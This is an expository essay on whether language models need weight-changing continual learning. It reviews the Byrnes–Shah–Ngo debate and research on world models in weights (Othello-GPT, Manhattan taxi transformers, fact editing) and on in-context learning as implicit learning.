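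The author concedes that under this scheme a model becomes more intelligent only when its developer trains the next version, but says that if the interval between versions shrank to a day or an hour, the process would in effect be continual learning. However, a model's private notes might not reach the next version's training data. One commenter recommends publishing notes online so that future models train on them, and another points out that businesses can't allow this with their internal documents. Keeping what a model learns in text protects these documents, but their contents never enter the weights.

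### "Not needed" and "soon solved"

People who are relaxed about continual learning tend to believe either that AI doesn't need it or that researchers will soon achieve it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, believes the first. Transformer quotes him as writing that developers only have to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". This contradicts Byrnes, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a weaker claim, that language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at about their current level without continual learning. Byrnes could accept that, since a technology can transform an economy without being able to build up a new field of science.

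A commenter under *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests a compromise. A company could fine-tune a general model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for a single firm and its departments. The model would rely on notes and long context windows for the rest. Its weights would change, but people would decide when and on what data. The commenter thinks this would be enough to automate many jobs, but says the cost would be harder to justify for a single podcaster such as Patel.

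The optimistic statements by Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic are of the second kind. As Transformer quotes them, neither said whether the solution would change a model's weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* says that on Patel's podcast Amodei discussed the approach based on context and notes. If he meant that approach, its success would support Shah but would not test Byrnes's claim about weights. Amodei's remark is also not very persuasive without the evidence he referred to, and Douglas's prediction of a satisfying solution in 2026 is loose enough that many results could count as fulfilling it.

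Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, set a much higher standard. He told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. According to Transformer, nobody had demonstrated this by the beginning of 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was more hopeful and thought the field was three to five major papers away from a solution.

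### Ngo's learned update rule

Ngo readily conceded that AGIs will need some way to edit their weights during deployment. He found it far-fetched that the inner algorithm would never have this ability, and thought Byrnes had tied his argument too closely to the neural networks of the time. Ngo's main question was what update rule would determine how the weights change in response to an experience. Developers might continue gradient descent in smaller steps, or training might produce a different rule along with the rest of the model, through meta-learning. Ngo thought the second more likely.

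Byrnes argued against the analogy between evolution and the development of AGI, which he defined by three conditions: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is an AGI by itself. He preferred to compare the genome to the code that programmers write, and a person's learning over a lifetime to the training run. In his comparison, people design the learning procedure and an AGI keeps using it.

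Evolution produced brains that change their own synapses, and the rules by which they change them. If gradient descent produced a network that changes its own weights by a rule nobody wrote, as Ngo describes, gradient descent would correspond to evolution and the network to the brain. A model that learns throughout its life would then be no evidence against the analogy between training and evolution.

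Ngo acknowledged that the comparison isn't exact, because people can't edit their genomes, while such a network could edit the weights that training had set. He thought the analogy held even without a strict separation of levels, because training shapes a network's large-scale structure much as evolution shaped the brain's. Training might turn the first few layers into a vision system and another region into a language system, and he didn't expect the inner algorithm to reorganise itself on that scale. He accepted that people might design a few large modules, but expected training to determine most of the detail within them.

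Byrnes replied that there might be little enough detail for people to supply it. He guessed that the regions of the neocortex all do roughly the same job, predicting one kind of data from another, with different connections and settings. Specifying these might take hundreds or a few thousand bits of information, but not millions. Programmers could get them through automated search, neuroanatomy or trial and error. He thought he and Ngo might agree about what such a system would look like and differ only in whether to call it evolution. People might not know why the learning rate was 1.85 in one region and 1.24 in another, but they would still understand how the system learned.

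Byrnes's example came from a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues that another commenter had pointed to, in which an evolutionary search rediscovered a known reinforcement learning method. Byrnes calculated that the search chose among fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ candidates, so it contributed at most 104 bits. To use the best formula it found, he would first have to write the ordinary code around it, probably thousands of lines. The researchers could also read the formula and explain why it worked.

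This suggests a way to tell which of them is right. Byrnes's comparison fits better if successful systems use an update rule that people wrote, with a search filling in some numbers, and Ngo's fits better if training produces a rule with millions of learned numbers that its developers can't explain. Ngo said that plain gradient descent during deployment would move him a little towards Byrnes, although he would probably still think evolution a good analogy for the early part of training. He would move further if AI turned out to consist of many specialised systems with built-in knowledge, a possibility Shah had raised. Ngo considered this the most likely way for Byrnes to be right about the analogy. Shah also thought learned update rules were plausible, but he saw no need to decide between them and gradient descent.

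The table compares the three positions as they stood in 2021. Christiano's comments are mainly about in-context learning, so the other answers in that column are Shah's.

| Question | Byrnes | Shah, with Christiano | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights hold a world model? | Yes, and it grows as training continues | Yes, though most facts may later move to external memory | He assumes that training stores facts and skills there |
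| Is in-context learning really learning? | In a limited sense, but not the AGI-hard kind | Yes, and training discovered it | He gives no general answer, but finds it odd to store a whole new skill outside the weights |
| Must the weights change during use? | Yes, even in the middle of a hard problem | No, retraining every few days or more could be enough | Yes |
| Who designs the update rule? | People, perhaps with a search to adjust the settings | Gradient descent could do, and a learned rule is also plausible | Training, through meta-learning |

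## Whether the weights contain a world model

Byrnes, Shah, Christiano and Ngo all assumed that training gives a model like GPT-3 a good deal of knowledge about the world. That could mean only that the weights store facts, as a long list could. A stronger claim is that the network's internal representations mirror the structure of a subject, so that, for example, towns near each other on a map have similar representations. An even stronger claim is that these representations are coherent, meaning that they agree with each other however the model arrives at them, and that the model's output depends on them. Byrnes's argument requires more than a list of facts, because he thinks new ideas build on the structure already there.

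### GPT-3 from the outside

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but never released its weights. Outside researchers could send it text and study the replies but couldn't examine its activations, so the public evidence about its world model is behavioural. Its trivia scores show that the weights store many facts, and its arithmetic suggests that they also store something more general. After some worked examples, GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, though Brown and colleagues found only 17 of 2,000 such problems when they searched the training data.

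A program can behave well without a world model, though. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move whenever no column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, no column is full in more than 99 per cent of positions, so the program would score nearly perfectly on a test that only counts legal moves.

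A better test is to present the same situation in two ways and see whether the model treats them alike. Vafa and colleagues tried this on eight language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. When the clues allowed only one arrangement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a successor to GPT-3, solved 83 per cent of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved all of them. The researchers then gave each model two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and checked whether it allowed the same further statements after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.33 and GPT-4 scored 0.21. These models are several generations old, but much closer to GPT-3 than current models are.

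Researchers can only study the insides of models whose weights they can obtain, such as GPT-2. It has nearly the same design as GPT-3, and its largest version has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. It is reasonable to expect GPT-3 to contain at least as much structure as GPT-2, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

### Finding and changing a stored fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for individual facts inside GPT-2. They ran the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should continue with "Seattle", and saved its activations. They ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activations at one position and layer. If "Seattle" became likely again, the restored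 activations must have carried the missing information.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Apart from just before the answer, restoring activations helped most at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers look up facts about a subject as the network processes its name.

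They then changed a single feed-forward matrix so that the same subject would lead to a different answer, such as Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. The edited model usually gave the new answer to rephrased questions too, but it may still get the consequences of the new fact wrong. Unlike the noise experiment, this one changes the weights, so it is direct evidence that they affect which fact the model produces. It is weaker evidence that the fact was stored in that matrix. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits could work just as well in layers where the noise experiment had found little sign of the fact.

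In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many facts a model's weights can store. They invented large numbers of people, each with a random birthday, birthplace, university, employer and other details. Because the details were random, they could calculate exactly how many bits a model needed to answer questions about them. Models stored about 2 bits per weight when they had seen each fact 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per weight when they had seen it 100 times.

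Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used a different method in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025). They trained models on random sequences, which a model can only memorise, and increased the amount of data until the models could memorise no more. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. The two estimates don't conflict, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that a model could recall, while Morris and colleagues counted everything it retained.

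At 2 bits per weight, GPT-3 could hold 350 billion bits, or about 44 gigabytes. It probably holds much less factual knowledge than that, because a fact that appears in only one Wikipedia article got far fewer than 1,000 exposures. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, GPT-3 would have only about 2 bits for each of its 300 billion training tokens, while specifying one token from its vocabulary of 50,000 takes nearly 16 bits, so the weights can't store the training text word for word. A network with limited space can predict more of the text by finding regularities in it, which is one reason to expect the weights to contain some structure as well as a list of facts.

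### A board inside Othello-GPT

Board games are convenient for looking for a world model, because researchers know the exact state of the board at every moment. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of her own turns them to her colour, so one move can change squares some distance away.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model has eight layers, vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data were lists of squares, with nothing about the board, the colours or the rules.

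After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a second copy on data that left out every game with one of the four opening moves. The second copy had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games it had never encountered.

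They then used a probe, a small program trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the network on many partial games and save the activations at one layer, at the position of the latest move.
2. Use ordinary software to work out the real board after each partial game, and label every square empty, black or white.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, using 80 per cent of the examples and leaving the network's own weights alone.
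4. Test the probe on the other 20 per cent.

A linear probe calculates softmax(Wx), where x is the vector of activations and W is a matrix of the probe's weights. It can only add up the activations in fixed proportions, so if it succeeds, the activations must already contain the information in a simple form. A more powerful probe might compute some of the information itself. In the extreme case, it could recover the list of moves from the activations and calculate the board from those moves. For this reason, Li and colleagues also trained probes on a network with random weights.

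Their best linear probe got 20.4 per cent of squares wrong on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on the random network. Adding one layer to the probe cut the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but hardly helped on the random one. The trained network seemed to represent the board in a complicated way.

Neel Nanda found a simpler explanation, published in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A black disc therefore switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn, although its colour stays the same. A single linear probe can't separate black from white across all turns, because the activations for the two colours keep reversing.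 When the labels were "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe read the board almost perfectly. A probe may therefore fail only because its labels don't match the categories the network uses.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe reads. To test that, researchers change the activations and see what happens, which they call a causal intervention. Li and colleagues took a partial game and chose one square to change, say from white to black. They then adjusted the activations until the probe read the new board:

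x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error measured against the new board, and α sets the size of each step. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the activations x instead of the weights. The researchers made the change at a middle layer and repeated it at each later layer, because information about the old board would otherwise re-enter the activations. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board.

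After the intervention, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 cases, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the new board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the new board, so it could not have appeared in the training data. The intervention reduced the average in those cases from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is good evidence that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and uses it to predict moves.

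The probe reads the board of the current game from the network's activations. The board exists only there, so it disappears when the game ends. The weights contain the procedure that turns a list of moves into a board and a board into legal moves. Training must have put that procedure into the weights, since a random network given the same moves does not produce a readable board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to other designs in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that the models represented the board in very similar ways. But Vafa and colleagues found that the training data made a large difference. They tested whether two networks from the original study treated different openings the same way when those openings led to the same board. The network trained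 on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games usually failed. Strong players choose only a small share of the possible moves, so training on their games may do less to make a network represent the whole board.

### Places and dates in a language model

Othello-GPT is not a language model in the usual sense, and its world has only 64 squares. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in Llama 2, in versions with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of places, people, artworks and other things through the model and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for the places and dates for the rest. The formula for a probe is

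Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

where each row of A contains the activations for one name, Y contains the true coordinates or dates, and λ discourages the probe from relying on large numbers that happen to fit the training examples.

Researchers score such probes by R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The largest model's score was about 0.9 for places around the world but much lower for places within New York City. A name like "Kyoto" contains no coordinates, so the information must come from the weights, even though the probe reads it from activations.

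A probe's high score at locating towns around the world from a model's activations supports the claim that internal representations roughly mirror the structure of the world. It doesn't prove that the model has a detailed map, because a probe can place a town fairly well if the activations show only which country it is in. It also doesn't show that the model uses the coordinates to answer questions, such as which route between two towns is shortest.

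### Three models of Manhattan

The best-known evidence against coherent world models comes from transformers trained on simulated taxi rides in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each ride listed its starting point, destination and a series of compass directions. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

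All the models did very well by the usual measures. Their top prediction was nearly always a legal turn. For pairs of places not in the training data, the first model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

The researchers then compared pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A model with an accurate map would allow the same next turns after either route, but these models often allowed different ones. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1 on this measure, and the others scored 0.10 or less. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's rides, resolving ambiguities in the model's favor where they could. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. A map drawn from correct rides, with random errors added at the same rate as the model's, looked much more like Manhattan.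 They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic direction. The direction that best matched the current activations correctly identified the taxi's location at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

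They also tested whether the model used this information. They chose two intersections, each one move from the same destination, that needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at one of them, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model made the move that was right for the other intersection. It never made that move without the change, and made it in 8 per cent of trials when they used random intersections.

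Another experiment shows that the weights store which intersections each street connects. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection, gave the model a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets it was the intersection at the other end, and for 93.3 per cent that intersection was among the top five. The input never lists these connections, so the model must have learned them in training. The map is therefore in the weights and the taxi's position on it is in the activations, a fairly clean division in this case.

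The model produced such a strange map because it sometimes represents the taxi at the wrong intersection. The 4,516 directions occupy a space with far fewer dimensions, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the signal for the current position is weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active one, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. This happens mostly on long rides. In training, a typical ride started 9 moves from its destination, but the pairs that Vafa and colleagues used for their map were typically 32 moves apart. The error is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, and the model recovers at later moves by using its earlier positions.

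Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, removing about two thirds of the failures. The score for treating equivalent routes alike rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate on rides with forced detours only from 63 to 72 per cent. Losing track of the position therefore explains a good part of the problem, but much of it remains after this repair.

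The reanalysis also confirms that the other two models have poor maps. The table shows the 2024 behavioural results beside Beckmann and colleagues' measure of whether the taxi's position can be read from the model's activations.

| Training routes | Score for treating equivalent routes alike | Valid rides when 10% of moves were random detours | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
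| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Random walks visit streets that an efficient driver would avoid, so the model has to learn more of the map to predict them. The same is true of random Othello games compared with championship games. Human text is in some ways more like the efficient routes, because people usually write what is relevant and leave out the alternatives. But it is also much more varied than a set of taxi rides, so neither case can be used to predict how good a language model's map of any particular subject will be.

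The network's design also matters, though less. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that extra layers helped a lot on the Manhattan task, while longer vectors hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues compared such a deep, narrow network with the original random-walk model. The deep network's position signal slipped a third as often, and it handled detours better, although its internal map was no more accurate.

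### Orbits without gravity

In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a trained network's knowledge helps it learn a related task. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its star is

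F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The simulated planets all obeyed this law. If the network had learned something like it, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on a sample of true forces and then used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five sets of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One contained a mass but no distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law all five times, so the task was possible.

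*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. Even after the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover the order of the intervals only roughly (R² = 0.86). The network can't calculate the distance between two bodies without an accurate representation of their positions.

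Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many earlier positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for force.

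The first network resembles Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton, who explained them with forces. The Kepler-like network predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accurate prediction did not favor a model based on forces. The 2025 result therefore looks more like evidence of a different world model than of no world model. That model is good for predicting orbits but of little use for calculating forces.

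Liu and colleagues' reply is limited because they used only linear probes and did not change the activations to see whether the network relied on what the probes found. Unlike Vafa and colleagues, they also kept the star's mass constant, so force depended only on position and was easier to represent. They got the Newtonian network by restricting what it could use, which they knew to do because they already knew the law.

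### A finished map and a new subject

These experiments make it very plausible that GPT-3's weights hold a great many facts and at least some structured knowledge that affects its output. Byrnes said the same in 2021. The coherence of that knowledge probably varies by subject, depending on how varied the training text is. The experiments don't settle Byrnes's dispute with Shah, because a network can have an excellent world model at the end of training and still be unable to extend it.

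During a game, Othello-GPT's activations hold a new, structured board that determines its moves. This favours Shah, because it shows that activations can do more than store loose notes. But training had already fixed what a board is, how many squares it has and how discs change colour, so the activations only fill in the current position. Byrnes was asking about something harder, more like learning a new kind of piece during a game, working out how it changes the tactics, and building further ideas on those. Similarly, the Manhattan model can follow a taxi along a route it has never encountered, but nobody tested whether it could take account of a street that opened after its training.

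The 2025 experiments come closer to testing this, and their results are discouraging even for learning that changes the weights. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained on Othello on 100 examples in which each board had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. A network that represents games by their boards should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board. The trained transformer scored 0.70 on this measure, the same as a transformer that had never learned Othello. It did worse than the untrained one, 0.62 against 0.84, on a second measure of whether it treated different boards differently. Four other kinds of network scored higher on the first measure after learning Othello, and networks that scored better overall also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as identifying which colour had more discs. So structure in the weights can help with new learning, but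 gradient descent doesn't automatically use it.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the orbit test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without changing their weights. Each prompt gave a planet's 450 positions and the force at 10 of them, and asked for the missing forces. The models were told that the numbers came from a planet orbiting a sun, but not that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although all three models could presumably have recited Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and stronger models have since replaced all three. It still distinguishes between having a law stored in the weights and recognising from a few new numbers that the law applies.

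## Whether learning within the context window is real learning

Christiano's best evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn was that GPT-3 could use material it had just read. Byrnes granted that GPT-3 "sorta" learns this way. Researchers have proposed several explanations of what the network does with the material, and how much Byrnes conceded depends on which is right.

### What examples did for GPT-3

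Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on many tasks besides trivia, giving it no worked examples, one, or as many as fit in the context window. They called the last condition few-shot learning. Another version of the paper, *GPT 3*, describes the result as slow learning by gradient descent combined with fast learning "implemented within the context activations of the model". This is close to Byrnes's distinction between outer and inner algorithms.

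| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word with rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The LAMBADA scores probably have little to do with learning a new skill. GPT-3 could already predict how a passage continues, but without examples, nothing in the prompt indicated that the passage ended after exactly one more word. Several examples with a blank at the end supplied that information. A single example made the score worse, perhaps because one case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

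The word puzzles are better evidence. GPT-3 could rarely do any of them from an instruction alone, and such artificial tasks are unlikely to appear in its training data, though Brown and colleagues couldn't confirm that. They concluded the model appears to learn these tasks while it is running. But GPT-3 already knew how to spell, so the examples may only have shown it which of its abilities to use.

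Even a hundred examples did not improve GPT-3's performance on reversed words, the last row of the table, though a person would understand the rule after two or three. Part of the reason is that a reversed word breaks into tokens with no obvious relation to the original ones. Inserted symbols probably make the other puzzle easier because they separate the word into single letters.

Even with 32 examples in its context window, GPT-3 also failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, while BERT-Large, a much smaller language model, scored 69.6 per cent after fine-tuning. The gap could mean that a model can learn something from changes to its weights that it can't learn from examples in its context window, but BERT-Large also had far more examples, and Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's left-to-right design makes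 it bad at comparing two sentences.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" places tasks on a spectrum, from those GPT-3 learned during training to those it learns from the examples in its prompt. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, so examples of translation can only bring out that ability. Unscrambling words and using invented ones are more likely to be new to it. The paper adds that it isn't clear how much people learn from scratch either.

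### Recognising a task or learning one

On the most sceptical account, examples in the context window only help the model identify a task it learned in training. GPT-3's news writing fits this account well. When Brown and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of a proposed news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. It wrote news reliably once they put three earlier articles in the context window, and three articles are hardly enough to teach a model to write news.

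Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, review the research on this question. They report that Xie and colleagues described in-context learning in 2022 as Bayesian inference, which means starting with a probability for each possible task and revising it in the light of the examples:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(examples | task) × P(task)

Suppose a model has to continue a list of countries and cities. Before it sees any examples, it gives a 60 per cent probability that the list pairs countries with their largest cities and a 40 per cent probability that it pairs them with their capitals. "France, Paris" fits both equally well, so the probabilities stay the same. "Australia, Canberra" has a probability of, say, 95 per cent in a list of capitals and 1 per cent in a list of largest cities, where it would be a mistake. The odds are now 0.40 × 0.95 to 0.60 × 0.01, or about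 63 to 1 in favour of capitals. The model's next answer will be much better, although it could already continue both kinds of list.

An experiment by Min and colleagues in 2022 supports this account. They replaced the answers in the examples with random ones, and performance did not fall sharply. A model that inferred the task from how questions were paired with answers should have done much worse. The models apparently relied on other features of the examples, such as the kind of text and the set of possible answers. However, Wei and colleagues found that larger models do begin to learn from examples with switched answers. A model that follows such examples contradicts what it learned in training, so it must be using the answers in them.

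The variety of the training data also seems to matter. Raventós and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained on a diverse enough set of regression problems learned new ones in a way that Bayesian inference over the training problems did not explain. Dherin and colleagues summarise this as the claim that true in-context learning depends on diverse training data.

Byrnes's position doesn't depend on which account is right. In the discussion under his 2026 essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a commenter asked whether he thought in-context learning was a poor approximation to Bayesian inference, or a good one that eventually runs out of capacity. Byrnes had no opinion on how good the approximation was, but replied that Bayesian inference can do no better than the hypotheses it can choose from. In the cases he cared about, he said, the true hypothesis was far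 outside that set, however long the context.

This is a strong objection if the hypotheses are a list of tasks from the training data. But a network that can combine what is stored in its weights has many more hypotheses available than it encountered in training. Byrnes's own banana hat is one such combination. The disagreement is then about the range of hypotheses a network can form this way. The Bayesian account doesn't settle that, because it describes which conclusion a model should draw from the examples but not how a network computes it or what range of conclusions the network can represent.

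### A learning algorithm in the activations

In 2022, two groups, one led by Ekin Akyürek and the other by Johannes von Oswald, proposed that a transformer can run a learning algorithm in its activations. Both studied linear regression, the task of finding the fixed proportions in which input numbers combine to give an output. Researchers like this problem because they can generate unlimited new cases and know the best possible answer to each.

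Suppose that y = w · x, where w is unknown, and the context window holds several pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). An ordinary learning program might start with the guess w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared error, ½ Σ(yᵢ − w · xᵢ)². With a step size of η, the new guess is w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x* is

η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x*)

An attention operation without the softmax can compute the same sum. It takes the dot product of the new input (the query) with each earlier input (a key), and adds up the values yᵢ weighted by the results. For example, if the context contains 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, the new input is 4, and η is 1/5, then the prediction is (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) / 5 = 12, which is correct. The network has in effect learned to multiply by 3, although no weight has changed and the weights don't have to store the number 3.

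Von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified transformers trained on such problems learn to make updates like these. According to Zewe (2023), in the MIT News article *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer of the same general design as GPT-3 can write a small linear model into its activations and train it with a simple algorithm. They then probed a network they had trained on these problems and recovered the regression solution from its activations. Akyürek told MIT that models within models could explain "almost all of the learning phenomena" in large models.

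This was good evidence that learning can take place in activations, since the network had never encountered the w it had to find. It also makes learning harder to distinguish from Bayesian inference. Dherin and colleagues note that the transformers could imitate ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the estimated proportions small. If the true proportions come from a normal distribution and the data contain normally distributed noise, ridge regression with the right setting gives the same estimate as Bayesian inference. The same network can therefore be running a learning algorithm and selecting among hypotheses it had from the start.

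It is much less clear whether GPT-3 does anything similar with text. Mike Lewis, a Facebook AI researcher who was not involved in Akyürek's work, described that work to Zewe as a stepping stone based on "the simplified case of linear regression". Akyürek's group had trained its network specifically for in-context learning, whereas GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text. Many of the proofs also apply only to attention without softmax, often with one attention operation per layer, and to prompts made of neat input-output pairs. In 2023, Dai and colleagues tested large GPT models on language tasks and concluded that in-context learning works like implicit fine-tuning, but their formal argument still assumed linear attention.

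The regression experiments also leave Byrnes's main question open. Byrnes wanted to know whether a network could learn a concept as new to it as "linear function" would be to someone who had never heard of one. In these experiments, training had already fixed the structure as a linear function, just as it had fixed the structure of Othello-GPT's board, and the context only had to supply the numbers in w.

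### The context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues went further than the regression studies in one respect, showing that any context affects a transformer layer exactly as a certain change to its weights would. Their result doesn't require linear attention or worked examples, and the proof takes only a few lines of algebra.

Let the query x be the last token of a prompt, and let C be the text before it. ("Query" has a different meaning in attention.) Let A(x) be the output of the attention part at x when the layer processes x alone, and let A(C, x) be the output at x when it processes C and x together. The feed-forward part then multiplies this output by a weight matrix W, so the context changes the result from WA(x) to WA(C, x).

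To get the same result without the context, W has to change by some matrix ΔW such that

(W + ΔW) A(x) = WA(C, x)

Subtracting WA(x) from both sides leaves ΔW A(x) = W(A(C, x) − A(x)). One solution is

ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row and ‖A(x)‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The solution works because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², so these cancel when ΔW multiplies A(x). It only requires that A(x) is not zero. ΔW has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

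For example, let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1).

1. With the context, the layer computes W(1, 1) = (1 + 2, 0 + 1) = (3, 1).
2. The context changes the attention output by (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and W turns this difference into (2, 1).
3. ‖A(x)‖² is 1, so ΔW is the column (2, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives [[2, 0], [1, 0]].
4. The changed matrix is W + ΔW = [[3, 2], [1, 1]]. Without the context, it turns (1, 0) into (3, 1).

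Both routes give (3, 1), whereas the original matrix without the context would have given (1, 0).

In GPT-3 and most other transformers, each part of a layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the context also reaches the end of the layer without passing through W. Dherin and colleagues therefore make a second change, which adds A(C, x) − A(x) to the layer's output. They then repeat this layer by layer. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

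GPT-3 never applies ΔW to its weights, so it does not make the transfer of information from activations to weights that Byrnes asked for. The software computes A(C, x) from the context, multiplies it by the same W as before, and eventually discards the activations. ΔW describes the context's effect on one calculation. A researcher can compute ΔW and apply it to a copy of the network, but only after running the original network on the context.

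Even if an engineer did store ΔW, it would be right only for the query it came from. Suppose a different query gives an attention output of (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The correct result is again (3, 1), but the stored matrix [[3, 2], [1, 1]] turns (0, 1) into (2, 1), the same result the original matrix would have given.

A different matrix, W + [[2, 1], [1, 0]], gives the right result for both queries. But it would fail on a third query whose attention output is (1, 1) with or without the context, because that query needs no change and this matrix would add (3, 1) to its result. In general, no fixed change to W reproduces a context's effect on every query. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest averaging the changes for many queries into one that is approximately right. Fine-tuning methods instead make lasting changes by gradient descent on many examples.

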